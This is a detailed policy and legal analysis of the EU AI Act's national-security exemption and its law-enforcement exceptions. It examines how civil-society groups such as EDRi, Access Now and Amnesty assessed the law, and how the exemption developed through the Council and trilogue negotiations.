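# The EU AI Act's national-security exemption and the limits of advocacy

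## What does the AI Act leave out for armies, security services and police?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in all 27 member states. In *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha describes it as essentially a product-safety law, which treats AI systems as goods that someone has to make safe and imposes stricter requirements as the risk rises. Article 5 bans a short list of practices, such as scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases. A longer list of "high-risk" systems, such as tools that screen job applicants, may enter the market only if the provider (the body that develops and supplies the system) and the deployer (the body that uses it) meet set duties. Chatbots and deepfakes are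 subject to lighter disclosure duties. General-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, have their own chapter.

The AI Act's rules do not bind systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, and some of them bind the police only loosely. Three organisations campaigned against both gaps for about three years: European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels-based network of digital-rights groups; Access Now, an international digital-rights organisation; and Amnesty International, the worldwide human-rights movement. Some of the legal argument came from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), an EDRi affiliate in The Hague. EDRi's *EU AI Act needs clear safeguards for AI systems* (2022) records that EDRi and Access Now endorsed ECNL's proposals on the exemption.

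The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts the proposal for an EU law of this kind. The European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council, where member states' governments negotiate and vote, then have to agree on a text. The member states' ambassadors prepare the Council's positions in closed meetings known as Coreper. Once Parliament and the Council each have a position, their negotiators settle the final wording with the Commission in trilogues, which are also closed, and both bodies vote on the result.

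The Commission's draft of the AI Act, published in April 2021, excluded only systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes", as quoted in ECNL's *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022). National security entered the text during the negotiations. According to European Sources Online, the Council took its position on 6 December 2022 and Parliament on 14 June 2023, the negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023, and the final votes followed on 13 March and 21 May 2024.

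### An exemption and a set of exceptions

The AI Act contains a national-security exemption and separate law-enforcement exceptions, which commentators often confuse. The exemption, in Article 2(3), removes a system from the Act entirely, based on the system's purpose and regardless of who operates it. The law-enforcement exceptions, scattered through the rest of the Act, leave police, migration and border authorities subject to it, but with weaker bans and less public disclosure.

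Article 2(3) excludes AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or ...". The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity", so a private contractor for an intelligence service gets the same treatment as the service itself. It also excludes systems that nobody sells or runs in the EU but whose output an army or security service uses there. Article 2(3) covers only "AI systems", whereas the exclusion for scientific research in Article 2(6) covers "AI systems or AI models". A company that sells a general-purpose AI model in the EU therefore probably keeps its duties for the model itself, even if an army is among its customers.

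"Exclusively" looks like a tight limit. How tight depends on recital 24, one of the numbered explanations that precede the articles. (Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital can't create duties by itself.) The recital sorts mixed cases by use:

- If a provider supplies a system from the start for an exempt purpose and a covered one, such as intelligence and policing, the system falls under the Act and the provider has to make it comply. This is what "dual-use system" means here.
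- If someone takes a military or security system and uses it for something else, even temporarily, the Act applies to that use. The body making the new use then has to ensure compliance.
- If someone takes a civilian or police system and uses it for defence or national security, that use falls outside the Act.

So "exclusively" applies to a particular sale or use, not to the whole life of a product. A security service can buy any compliant system on the open market and use it in ways the Act would forbid a police force.

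The police, by contrast, always have the Act to reckon with. Take live remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, by face or body, while the cameras are filming. Article 5(1)(h) bans its use for law enforcement in publicly accessible places, then permits it where strictly necessary for one of these aims:

- searching for missing persons and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
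- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a genuine terrorist threat;
- finding suspects of listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

*France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) counts sixteen crimes on that list. The conditions are fairly demanding. The member state must first pass a law allowing such use. The police must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (a check of how the system could harm people's rights) and register the system. A court or independent authority must approve each use, though in an emergency the police may start first and apply within 24 hours. The police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a specifically targeted person.

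The Act restricts the police less in other areas. They may identify a suspect afterwards from recordings, which the Act classes as high-risk, and they have up to 48 hours to ask for approval. They need no approval for the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. The ban on predicting who will commit a crime covers only predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban on emotion recognition covers only workplaces and schools, so it does not apply to police interviews or border posts.

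The Act also requires less disclosure to the public. Police, migration and border authorities register their high-risk systems in a non-public section of the EU database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open, so a journalist can't look up what a police force is running. Exempt systems have no entry in the database at all. Article 50 also lifts several duties to tell people about an AI system where the law authorises its use against crime.

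### One face-recognition system, three situations

Suppose a company makes a live face-recognition system for use in streets and squares.

**(a) The company sells it only to an intelligence agency.** The Act places no duties on either of them. The company needs no risk management or documentation under the Act, and the agency needs no assessment, registration or judge's approval. Any limits come from other law.

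**(b) The company sells it to the agency and to the police.** The system is now dual-use, and the company is the provider of a high-risk product. It has to manage risks, control the quality of its training data, write technical documentation, build in automatic logs and human oversight, and put the product through a conformity assessment (a check against the Act's requirements). The police are subject to the ban on live identification and may use it only for the three permitted aims, under the conditions attached. Neither the ban nor its conditions apply when the agency uses the same product for intelligence.

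The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The impact assessment, registration and approval are also part of Article 5, so on the face of it the police must already meet those requirements. The general high-risk duties start only on 2 December 2027, because *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), a law of July 2026 known as the "AI omnibus", delayed them by sixteen months. Systems already on the market by then are exempt from those duties until someone significantly changes their design, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

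**(c) The agency buys it for intelligence, and later the cameras point at a protest.** Whether the Act applies depends on who is using the system and why. If the police borrow it to look for offenders or keep order, that is law enforcement, and the Act applies even if they use it for only one afternoon. Scanning the crowd to see who turned up would be illegal, because it targets no specific individual. Looking for one suspect could be legal if the crime is on the Act's list, national law allows the search and the search is approved. The high-risk duties would apply from the dates given above. But if the agency runs the cameras itself to gather intelligence on a threat to national security, the use stays exempt.

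The cameras and the crowd are the same in both versions of (c), and Article 2(3) contains no duty to notify anyone of the choice of label or to justify it. The Act's definition of law enforcement includes protecting public security, so ordinary protest policing is covered. Maggiore and her co-authors therefore overstate the gap when they write that police with national-security concerns could now freely target demonstrations. Still, a state could try to avoid the rules by choosing the national-security label.

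### The dispute over the Treaty

The legal case for the exemption rests on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". On this view, the Act only restates a limit the Treaty already sets. Recital 24 cites the same article and adds that security work has its own operational needs and national rules, and that public international law is the better framework for the use of lethal force.

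Critics respond with La Quadrature du Net, which the EU's Court of Justice decided on 6 October 2020 together with a twin case, Privacy International. *Privacy International and Quadrature du Net* (Tzanou and Karyda, 2022) analyses both judgments. They concerned national rules that made telecoms companies keep customers' data, or hand it over, for security purposes. The Court held that EU law still applied because the state had enlisted private firms. A government can't avoid EU law just by citing national security, since only what the state does by itself falls outside it.

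Douwe Korff, an emeritus professor of international law, had argued along similar lines before the Council settled its position, in his *Opinion on the implications of the exclusion from new binding European instruments* (2022), which ECNL commissioned. In ECNL's summary, the opinion holds that the Act cannot contain a blanket national-security exemption, because any exemption must be proportionate and must not undermine other EU law, such as data protection. It also says that the Act should cover military and dual-use systems, as well as EU agencies such as Europol (police) and Frontex (borders), and that legislators should prohibit systems whose results nobody can explain or challenge. Otherwise, ECNL warned, the whole military-industrial-political complex would become "a largely digital rights-free zone". The final law does cover the EU agencies and dual-use systems, but it gives the rest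 the blanket exemption that Korff said it could not contain.

Plixavra Vogiatzoglou (2024), in *The AI Act National Security Exception*, compares the adopted text with the judgment. She mainly objects to the words "regardless of the type of entity", which leave out the Court's distinction between purely governmental activity and activity involving private firms. Governments had proposed almost the same wording in 2021, in the Council's version of a planned regulation on electronic privacy. The Court's case law outranks an ordinary regulation, so Vogiatzoglou thinks a future ruling could bring the exemption back into line with it.

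Her "arguably" seems right. The 2020 judgments dealt with a law that already regulated telecoms companies, and the Court refused to let governments exempt those companies from it. In the AI Act, the legislators themselves wrote the exemption. A court could accept that choice without contradicting La Quadrature du Net, unless it found that the Treaties or the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbid it. *National Security and New Forms of Surveillance* reasonably calls the reach of EU law in this area "unclear and convoluted".

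Vogiatzoglou's other, more practical objection is that national security is hard to distinguish from public security, which is police business. The Court defines national security as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, above all against activities that could seriously destabilise a country, such as terrorism. EU law defines public security in much the same terms. The Court distinguishes the two by holding that a threat to national security is more serious and more specific than the general, permanent risk of crime and disturbance. But a company can't apply that test when it puts a product on the market, and intelligence services and police increasingly work together. Tech Policy Press' *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* argues that governments in the EU and in candidate countries already use the national-security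 label to escape scrutiny.

### Did the Commission close the loophole?

The European Commission interprets the exemption in paragraphs 22 to 28 of its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices*, published in February 2025. Under paragraph 22, the exemption depends on the system's purpose and can cover private operators working for the state. Paragraph 23 adopts the Court's definition of national security, notes that it does not cover road safety or the administration of justice, and quotes the Court's holding that a security purpose "cannot render EU law inapplicable". Paragraphs 24 and 25 follow recital 24 on later changes of use and on dual-use systems, and add that a body switching a system to a new purpose must verify compliance beforehand.

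Under paragraph 26, an exempt use of an AI system stays exempt even if the system otherwise falls under the Act. The Commission's example is live biometric identification by a security agency, or by a private operator working for an intelligence agency, to gather intelligence. But under paragraph 27, the Act applies whenever police use AI to prevent, detect or prosecute crime, or to guard against threats to public security. Paragraph 28 confirms that the Act applies to Europol and Frontex.

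EDRi's *One year of the AI Act* credits the guidelines with "closing the dangerous loophole around what counts as a 'national security' use". The claim has some merit as a statement about the definition, because a government that wanted to call ordinary protest policing "national security" would now have to argue against the Commission as well as the Court.

As a statement about the exemption, it is too generous. Under paragraph 5, the guidelines are non-binding and only the Court can give an authoritative interpretation. Paragraph 26 does not narrow the exemption for an intelligence agency, so the result in case (a) above is unchanged. It even extends the exemption to a hired private firm, although on Vogiatzoglou's reading of the 2020 judgment, EU law should apply in that situation. EDRi seems to have known that the larger gap was still open, because the same article twice calls for removing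 blanket exemptions for national security.

### How much difference does the exemption make?

Some lawyers expect the exemption to have little effect. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital-rights lawyer whom Maggiore and colleagues interviewed, rejects the idea that whatever the Act exempts is allowed, because "there are many national, Constitutional laws, protecting fundamental rights". Vogiatzoglou adds that European data-protection rules still apply where the personal data came from private companies or the police, and that the European Convention on Human Rights has no general exclusion for national security. A state that violates rights with an exempt system remains liable.

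Vogiatzoglou also doubts that suppliers will gain much from the exemption. Security agencies often lack the money and skill to build AI alone, so they depend on industry. To use the exemption, a supplier would have to develop one product for the agencies and another, compliant one for everybody else. Since the Act's technical requirements are fairly basic, the saving may not justify a second product, and the exemption might be more of a "power play" than a working rule. Justinas Lingevičius of Vilnius University notes in Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* that some companies do serve both markets, which worries him because the line between military and civilian AI is blurring.

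If Vogiatzoglou is right, agencies will get better-documented products, which is useful but doesn't restrict how they use them. The ban on live identification applies only to use, so a company can lawfully sell the same compliant system to the police and the intelligence service, and only the police will need a judge's approval to use it.

Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches the legal and ethical issues of AI at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, finds the other laws less reassuring than Ekker does. She told Maggiore and her colleagues that in most cases oversight "only kicks in after the violation has taken place". This is a strong objection, because the Act's distinctive contribution is its advance checks, which Article 2(3) removes. Courts can still condemn the surveillance later under a constitution or human-rights law, if somebody brings a case. Van Brakel doubts that many people will, because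 public-sector AI often affects vulnerable people, who may be unable to complain or may not trust that anyone will take the complaint seriously.

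## What do EDRi, Access Now and Amnesty say they won and lost?

The fullest account of the campaign's results is Amnesty International's *EU’s AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), a joint analysis dated 3 April 2024. Its eleven contributors include Ella Jakubowska of EDRi, Caterina Rodelli and Daniel Leufer of Access Now, Mher Hakobyan of Amnesty, and staff of ECNL and other allies. They compared the text of 6 March 2024, a week before Parliament's final vote, with what their coalition had demanded for three years. The coalition wanted lawmakers to give people affected by AI ways to hold its users to account, limit surveillance by national-security, police and migration authorities, resist Big Tech lobbying, and address AI's environmental impact.

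The contributors arranged their findings by demand. Sorting the main ones by who uses the AI system makes a pattern easier to see:

| | Companies and ordinary public bodies | Police and migration authorities | National-security users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public register | Providers register high-risk systems; public bodies also register their use, private companies don't | Shorter entry, in a section closed to the public | None |
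| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Duty for certain deployers; public bodies publish a summary | Duty, but no public summary | None |
| Emotion recognition | Ban at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons | No ban; high-risk duties | None |
| Live face recognition | No ban in the Act; high-risk duties | Ban on law-enforcement use in public places, with three exceptions | None |
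| Retrospective face recognition | No ban; high-risk duties | No ban; high-risk duties and an approval rule with gaps | None |
| Exports | No limits, even on systems illegal in the EU | No limits | None |

In the first three rows, the protections get weaker from left to right. The last column shows no protections under the AI Act in any row.

The face-recognition rows are less clear-cut. The Act's ban on live recognition covers only law enforcement, so it doesn't apply to a supermarket that scans faces at the door. In its reply to a Commission questionnaire, *Targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high-risk* (2025), Access Now accepts that Article 5 doesn't cover such scanning but argues that EU data-protection law forbids it anyway. If that's right, companies face a stricter rule than the police do, but under data-protection law rather than the AI Act.

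The Act sets no limits on exports. An EU company may sell abroad a system it couldn't lawfully sell at home, and high-risk systems made for export don't need the usual technical safeguards.

### Wins with pieces missing

The contributors claim two gains outright. They write that they "successfully convinced EU institutions" of the need for fundamental rights impact assessments and persuaded decision-makers to put transparency duties on deployers as well as providers. Both gains matter because a product-safety law mainly regulates the maker, but the harm from a system that scores benefit claims, for example, depends a lot on which office uses it and on whom.

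The joint analysis offers no evidence that the campaign caused these changes. It notes that transparency duties originally fell only on providers, so the text moved in the direction the groups wanted. Their claim is plausible, though others may have wanted the same changes.

They also count some smaller successes. High-risk systems must be accessible to people with disabilities, though the coalition wanted this rule for all systems. The Act partially bans predictive policing, live face recognition, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation (sorting people by traits such as ethnicity, based on their faces or bodies). People can complain to a regulator and ask for an explanation of some decisions, but public-interest organisations can't lodge complaints themselves. Providers of large general-purpose models must document their energy consumption.

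Late in the negotiations, lawmakers weakened the impact assessment by dropping the requirement to involve outside parties, including the people affected. The article also does not explicitly require deployers to judge whether a risk is acceptable, or to prevent it. On the groups' reading, a welfare office could meet the requirement by writing down that its system might discriminate and describing what it would do if that happened. Anti-discrimination law would still apply, but the assessment itself would not have prevented any discrimination.

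The registration rules have a similar gap. The Commission's draft treated every system on the high-risk list as high-risk. After industry lobbying, the final text lets a provider decide that its own system isn't high-risk, as long as it registers the system and publicly explains why. The provider doesn't have to give that public explanation when the customer is a police or migration authority.

Neither of the two main gains is in effect yet. *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* (Henning, 2026) reported that the register had slipped to mid-to-late 2027. The general duty to make impact assessments has been postponed to December 2027, and the Commission is still taking comments on a draft form for them, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Except for police use of live face recognition, where the assessment is already compulsory, it's too early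 to know whether the groups' best results will restrain anybody.

### Do the partial bans make things worse?

The harshest charge in the joint analysis is that some of the partial bans may have the opposite effect. The contributors argue that by listing the cases in which police may scan crowds live, the Act paves the way for countries to legalise the practice for the first time in the EU. Thierry Breton, then an EU commissioner, had called the rule "a full ban…with only three exceptions". Access Now replied in *Human rights protections…with exceptions* (2023), published six days after the political deal, that the rule was a guidebook for using the technology, not a full ban.

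The charge holds if data-protection law already ruled out live scanning of crowds, because the Act's exceptions would then loosen that ban. If police could already scan crowds under vague national powers, the Act tightens the law. The groups think the older law was stricter. They make a similar point about retrospective recognition, where they read one of the Act's safeguards as letting police search on mere suspicion of any crime.

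They have a point about the political signal, but the Act doesn't authorise live recognition by itself. A country that wants to use it has to pass a law and meet the Act's conditions. EDRi has since argued, in its one-year review, that Hungary's 2025 rules on scanning protesters break those conditions. EDRi found the ban disappointing, but its case against Hungary would have been weaker without it.

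Emotion recognition is a more straightforward loss. Parliament had voted to ban it in workplaces, schools, policing and migration, but according to Access Now, pressure from member states removed the last two. The remaining ban has an exception for medical and safety reasons. Access Now fears that companies will use this exception to sell "aggression detection" software, some of which rates Black men as more aggressive than white men. The European Commission's example of the exception is software that monitors how tired a pilot is, which isn't very reassuring because the Act doesn't count fatigue as an emotion.

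Access Now has tried to win some of this back through its interpretation of the Act. Its 2025 reply to the Commission discusses iBorderCtrl, a pilot project that was meant to judge from travellers' emotions whether they were telling the truth. Access Now argues that the ban on emotion recognition in the workplace should apply, because a border post is the guard's workplace. This interpretation seems strained, and the joint analysis, which two Access Now staff helped to write, treats emotion recognition by migration authorities as still legal.

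The groups see the least protection in migration. The #ProtectNotSurveil coalition, which includes all three, published *A dangerous precedent* (EDRi, 2024) on 13 March 2024, the day Parliament voted on the Act. The coalition objects that lawmakers refused to ban discriminatory risk assessments of migrants, or forecasting tools that help authorities push people back at a border. The high-risk list also omits fingerprint scanners and tools for predicting migration. AI in the EU's large migration databases, such as Eurodac, doesn't have to comply with the Act until 2030.

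The coalition calls the result a "parallel legal framework" for police, migration and national-security authorities. The phrase fits police and migration authorities but is too mild for security services, which the Act doesn't cover at all when acting in that role. The coalition also warns that governments could "in theory" use the national-security exemption in any matter of migration or policing. A government could try, but it would be going against the Commission's 2025 guidelines.

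### The empty column

The joint analysis claims no gain on national security. It says a government could now invoke national security to introduce biometric mass surveillance without an impact assessment or evidence that the system works properly and treats groups equally. It also repeats ECNL's phrase about a digital rights-free zone, this time to describe the adopted text.

They accept that national security can justify exceptions, but they object to a blanket one. They wanted governments to justify exceptions case by case under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. They also worry that countries lack clear procedures for checking whether a claimed threat is real and serious enough. This is probably their most practical complaint, because it would matter even if the EU's Court of Justice upheld the exemption. They are more confident than the case law justifies that the Court would not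 uphold it. They add that the Council of Europe, a separate human-rights organisation, has put broad national-security exemptions into its AI convention, so the EU's choice may already be spreading.

The joint analysis discusses the national-security part of Article 2(3) but not the military exclusion. One likely reason is that the groups were judging the law against their own demands, and the relevant demand concerned national security, policing and migration. Korff's opinion for ECNL had argued in 2022 that the Act should cover military systems, so the groups knew of the idea. It is unclear from the analysis whether they accepted the exclusion or thought it hopeless to fight, so the analysis can't be cited as a finding that they fought for limits on military AI and lost.

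### Three organisations, three emphases

Access Now gave the harshest assessment. When negotiators announced the deal in December 2023, Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation, Carme Artigas, said the text had "no loopholes". Access Now replied that outsiders couldn't check this because the text wasn't public, and that the parts already known contained several loopholes. It added that some gaps had "always existed", because even Parliament had been reluctant to ban the most dangerous AI systems at borders and the Act's approach limited protection to a list of uses.

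Three months later, in *The EU AI Act* (2024), Access Now put more weight on the final negotiations. It wrote that Parliament had entered them with "a very strong text, but it fell at the final hurdle". It also accused lawmakers of broadening the national-security exemption beyond what the EU treaties allow.

The two accounts seem to conflict, but both can be true. Parliament held a strong position on emotion recognition and lost half of it. For many border technologies, it had never asked for a ban. A better final round of bargaining could only have saved what was still under negotiation. The military exclusion was also a gap from the start, since it was in the Commission's first draft.

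Amnesty blamed governments more directly. In Amnesty International's *EU: Artificial Intelligence rulebook fails to stop proliferation of abusive technologies* (2024), Hakobyan called the law a "milestone" but said the EU and its 27 member states had put the interests of industry and law enforcement ahead of people's rights. The statement focuses on exports and on unequal protection for migrants. In it, Amnesty also urged countries outside the EU not to give in to the same pressures. The statement doesn't mention the national-security exemption, which the joint analysis criticised at length three weeks later.

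EDRi was gentler. Jakubowska told the Washington Post in December 2023, in remarks reprinted in Truthout's *EU's AI Act Falls Short*, that "some human rights safeguards have been won", though she found it hard to be excited. On the day the Act entered into force, EDRi asked on social media whether it had delivered what civil society wanted and answered "Not really", but acknowledged some "silver linings". ARTICLE 19 is a free-expression organisation in the same coalition, and its *EU modest step taken as AI law comes into effect* (2024) lists what these might be: technical requirements for developers, some transparency from public bodies, accessibility, redress and a few red lines. ARTICLE 19 also wanted lawmakers to fill gaps, including the blanket exemption for national security.

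A year on, EDRi described the Act as a landmark and as proof that governments "can and will draw red lines" where AI does the most damage. It also said civil society was "generally lukewarm" about the law and criticised the "glaring exception" for national security. EDRi agreed with Access Now about most of the gaps but gave more credit to the rest of the law.

### Defending a law they had criticised

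By 2026 all three groups were defending the Act against the AI omnibus. In March 2024 Amnesty had said that the Act "fails to take basic human rights principles on board". Amnesty International's *How EU proposals to “simplify” tech laws will roll back our rights* (2026), published that April, called it "one of the most ambitious attempts globally" to protect people from AI harms, though it still described the Act's transparency rules as weak. The two statements are less contradictory than they sound, because in 2024 Amnesty was comparing the Act with the law it had asked for, and in 2026 with the omnibus proposals, which it thought were worse.

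The most recent joint assessment is EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), which nine organisations, including all three groups, issued in June. The groups call impact assessments one of the few important safeguards to survive, but worry that deployers will reuse their data-protection paperwork and skip the harder questions. Providers that exempt their own systems must still register them, after campaigners pushed hard against a Commission plan to delete the duty. But the public entry will no longer include the provider's reasons or the countries where the system is on sale. The groups refused to call this a victory and asked Parliament and the governments to reject the whole package, but it became law in July.

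The same paper briefly lists two gaps that lawmakers keep ignoring: emotion recognition by police and migration authorities, and the export of systems that are illegal in the EU. It does not mention the national-security exemption, which was on the coalition's list in 2024 and on EDRi's in 2025. The omission may not mean much, since the paper is about an amending law with other aims, but the groups did include two other old complaints. They seem to have concentrated on keeping what is on the left-hand side of the table.

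In *One year on, the new European Commission is abandoning human rights* (2025), Access Now accused the Commission of deregulating everything "except when it comes to policing and migration", where it was proposing new powers for Europol and more money for digital border control.

The groups have published much less about their own campaign than about the law. Their reviews don't explain which tactics worked, what the coalition prioritised when it couldn't have everything, or whether it should have fought the exemption differently. *One Year On, EU AI Act Collides with New Political Reality* (Rodelli and Chander, 2025) comes closest to reflecting on strategy. Sarah Chander, now at the Equinox Initiative for Racial Justice, had led the coalition's AI work for three years. She and Rodelli argue that the Act tried to combine two irreconcilable goals, regulating harmful AI and making Europe an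 AI superpower, and that military demand and private profit increasingly dictate AI policy.

Rodelli and Chander write that "this is not a fight for the best version of the AI Act". They want campaigners to challenge public spending on surveillance and the political agenda behind it. This is less of a break with three years of amendments and open letters than it sounds. Rodelli and Chander don't say what the coalition should have done instead, and they also ask readers to resist the erosion of "hard-won protections", which is close to what EDRi asked for on the same anniversary.

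## Where in the negotiations did the groups' influence run out?

The groups influenced the Commission's proposal and Parliament's text but had very little influence on the Council. Their own reviews don't record when they lost each point, but the successive drafts show it fairly closely. The table tracks the national-security exemption and the ban on emotion recognition through those drafts.

| Draft | Uses it excluded | Where it banned emotion recognition |
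|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | Military | Nowhere |
| First Council draft, November 2021 | Military, national security | Nowhere |
| Council position, December 2022 | Military, defence, national security | Nowhere |
| Parliament position, June 2023 | Military | Work, education, policing, borders |
| Council compromise, 24 November 2023 | Military, defence; a separate, softer clause on national security | Work, education |
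| Final law, 2024 | Military, defence, national security | Work, education |

### Who added national security, and when?

The best-known account, by Maggiore and colleagues for the journalists' network Investigate Europe, gives France the leading role. It draws on more than 100 documents from Coreper meetings and interviews with people who took part in the negotiations. According to the minutes, France's representative told the other ambassadors on 18 November 2022 that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". This statement alone does not show that France turned a military exclusion into a national-security one that month.

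The clause was already in the draft a year before France defended it in November 2022. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) is a progress report from Slovenia, which then held the Council's rotating presidency. (Later Council notes on the Act have the same title, so only their dates tell them apart.) It describes an explicit exclusion of national security as the main change to the Act's scope, and already relies on the Treaty argument for it. Slovenia had asked governments for written comments in October 2021, and 18 replied. The report doesn't identify which governments wanted the clause, so France may have had a hand in it.

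Security officials had got involved early. Interior and justice ministers discussed the Act in July 2021, three months after the Commission published it. Slovenia's draft also widened the purposes for which police could use live face recognition and took crime analytics off the high-risk list. Senior police officers lobbied too, through an informal group they had set up called the European Clearing Board. According to a document quoted in Statewatch's *Automating Authority*, the board's lobbying "triggered important changes in the Council position", including exceptions from having to publish which AI systems the police use. The Council's position did contain such exceptions, though lobbyists tend to overstate their own success.

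The Council adopted that position unanimously on 6 December 2022. It now excluded defence as well and applied the exclusion "regardless of the type of entity".

### What the campaign won first

EDRi claims to have influenced an earlier text, the Commission's 2021 proposal. In *From ‘trustworthy AI’ to curtailing harmful uses*, it points out that the proposal listed banned uses, while the Commission's preparatory White Paper did not. It says several Commission officials told campaigners that the proposal would not have included the bans without them. An adviser to Margrethe Vestager, the commissioner for digital policy, said of the groups' impact, "I would not have imagined this a year ago". EDRi also cites a supporting letter from 116 members of Parliament and a petition campaign, Reclaim Your Face, against biometric mass surveillance. This is a self-assessment and some of the evidence is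 anonymous, but the change between the two Commission texts is on record.

The groups also reacted quickly to the national-security clause. ECNL proposed deleting it in March 2022, four months after Slovenia's draft. EDRi reported that ECNL's main example was Pegasus, spyware developed for national security that governments then used in criminal investigations and against journalists and dissidents. ECNL argued that a developer can't know whether a customer will use a system to investigate drug dealers or a bomb threat.

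ECNL asked for much less on military AI. It wanted legislators to clarify the scope of "military purposes", but the groups did not formally demand the removal of the military exclusion.

Parliament gave the groups most of what they wanted on national security. It adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). The Council of the EU's *Digital files* (2023), a briefing for security officials, confirms that this position did not exclude national security from the Act. Parliament had left the Commission's military exclusion unchanged and added the impact assessment and a much longer list of bans.

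The European AI & Society Fund's *Making the AI Act work* (2023), a report for the campaign's funders, credits the groups with "remarkable achievements" in Parliament's text. It describes the Council as traditionally less accessible to them and warns that the trilogues could weaken the bans and widen the exceptions for police and immigration authorities, which is roughly what happened. Its guess that Spain might be the most likely of the next three presidency holders to favour a strong rights-based law was less accurate. Maggiore and colleagues report that in October 2023 Spain's ambassador told Coreper that predictive policing was "an important tool for the effective work of law enforcement".

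That September, more than 60 organisations, including all three groups, signed *The AI Act Must Protect the Rule of Law*, an open letter that Amnesty International published. They asked legislators to:

- reject the Council's exclusion of national security;
- require impact assessments for all high-risk systems;
- restore the Commission's original rule on which systems count as high-risk.

The groups got part of their second request and neither of the other two. ECNL was also fighting a similar exclusion in the Council of Europe's talks on an AI convention, as it explained in EDRi's *Potential loopholes in the AI Act could allow use of intrusive tech* (2023).

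### What did the governments want?

At a Coreper meeting after the French statement, Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria supported France's position. Together with France, they have about 43 per cent of the EU's population. Four or more governments representing over 35 per cent can block a law of this kind, so these nine could have blocked the Act.

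Governments relied on the Treaty for national security, but on policing they mostly argued that the authorities already used these tools or expected to need them. France wanted police to be able to search for a person by a badge or accessory that shows a religious belief or political opinion, if that person was involved in violent extremism or posed a terrorist risk. Greece asked for prisons and border zones to be left out of any ban. France also warned that companies might move to regions "where fundamental rights did not play a role".

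Some of these reasons are serious. A police force looking for a kidnapped child has a stronger claim to live face recognition than a shop does. But these reasons support exceptions with conditions, which the governments had accepted for the police. They don't explain why security services should face no conditions at all under the Act, so the governments needed the Treaty argument to justify that.

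### Emotion recognition, from four settings to two

The Commission had only classed police and migration uses of emotion recognition as high-risk, whereas Parliament wanted to ban it in the four settings listed in the table.

Spain, which then held the Council presidency, offered the ambassadors two compromises in a note of 17 October 2023. The first would have banned specific uses in all four settings, but not the screening of crowds, and had exemptions for medical and safety reasons and for "possibly beneficial use cases". The second would have applied the ban only in workplaces and education, and kept police and border uses as high-risk.

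Spain consulted the other governments between 9 and 23 November. Only the second option remained in the Council of the EU note of 24 November, which refers to the member states' "very limited flexibilities" on bans. When the ambassadors met on 29 November, Denmark said a ban should apply only where there was a risk of discrimination, and the Netherlands, Portugal and Slovakia took similar positions.

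The same day, fifteen organisations, again including all three groups, sent the Council a letter, *Council risks failing human rights in the AI Act* (2023). It criticised partial bans on emotion recognition, biometric identification and predictive policing, and asked the Council not to include a blanket exemption for national security. By then Spain's compromise was five days old and the ambassadors presumably had their instructions, so the letter may have been meant as much for the press as for them.

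The Council had therefore dropped the half of the ban that covered police from its offer before the last trilogue began. Parliament could still have insisted on it in December, but the final law contains the version from Spain's November note.

### The last trilogue

The negotiators met at 3pm on Wednesday 6 December. Agence Europe, a Brussels news agency, reports that they stopped at 1pm on Thursday, resumed at 9am on Friday and finished shortly before midnight. An official who was there told Maggiore and colleagues that "we were exhausted", and that the negotiators reached the bans only at 6am. This was probably Thursday morning, because Agence Europe reports that Friday's session was devoted to banned practices and national security. If so, the negotiators had about twenty hours off before the most important session, and tiredness explains less than the official's account suggests.

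Parliament's side was also divided. In *Die Wunschliste der Mitgliedstaaten*, Henning published the package of changes the Council demanded during the talks. Citing the news site Euractiv, he writes that the liberal negotiator Dragoș Tudorache supported the package for a time, as did Iratxe García Pérez, who led Parliament's Socialist group and whose party was in government in Spain. Brando Benifei, the Socialists' chief negotiator, opposed it, and Parliament's team eventually answered with its own list of demands.

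Parliament's tougher position won some concessions even on policing. The Commission had originally proposed a list of 32 crimes for which police could use live face recognition. The Council's package listed 19, and the law has 16. For searches of recorded footage, the Council had offered only a duty to notify the authorities, but the law generally requires approval.

On national security, Parliament seems to have gained some ground and then lost it. In October, Spain suggested softer wording, under which the Act would be "without prejudice" to the member states' responsibility for national security, "in line with EU law". In its November note, Spain explained that a change was needed because Parliament appeared to have "no flexibility" to accept the Council's version. Spain now proposed splitting the clause, so that military and defence systems would stay outside the Act and a separate sentence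 would protect the member states' competences over "public security or national security". This was worse for the groups in one respect, because public security is police work.

The package that Henning published drops public security and, among exclusions based on a system's purpose, keeps only the one for systems used "exclusively for military or defence purposes". Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* (2023), the press release on the deal, describes the exclusion the same way and mentions national security only as a competence of the member states. The final Article 2(3) includes the sentence about competences but also restores national security to the list of excluded purposes.

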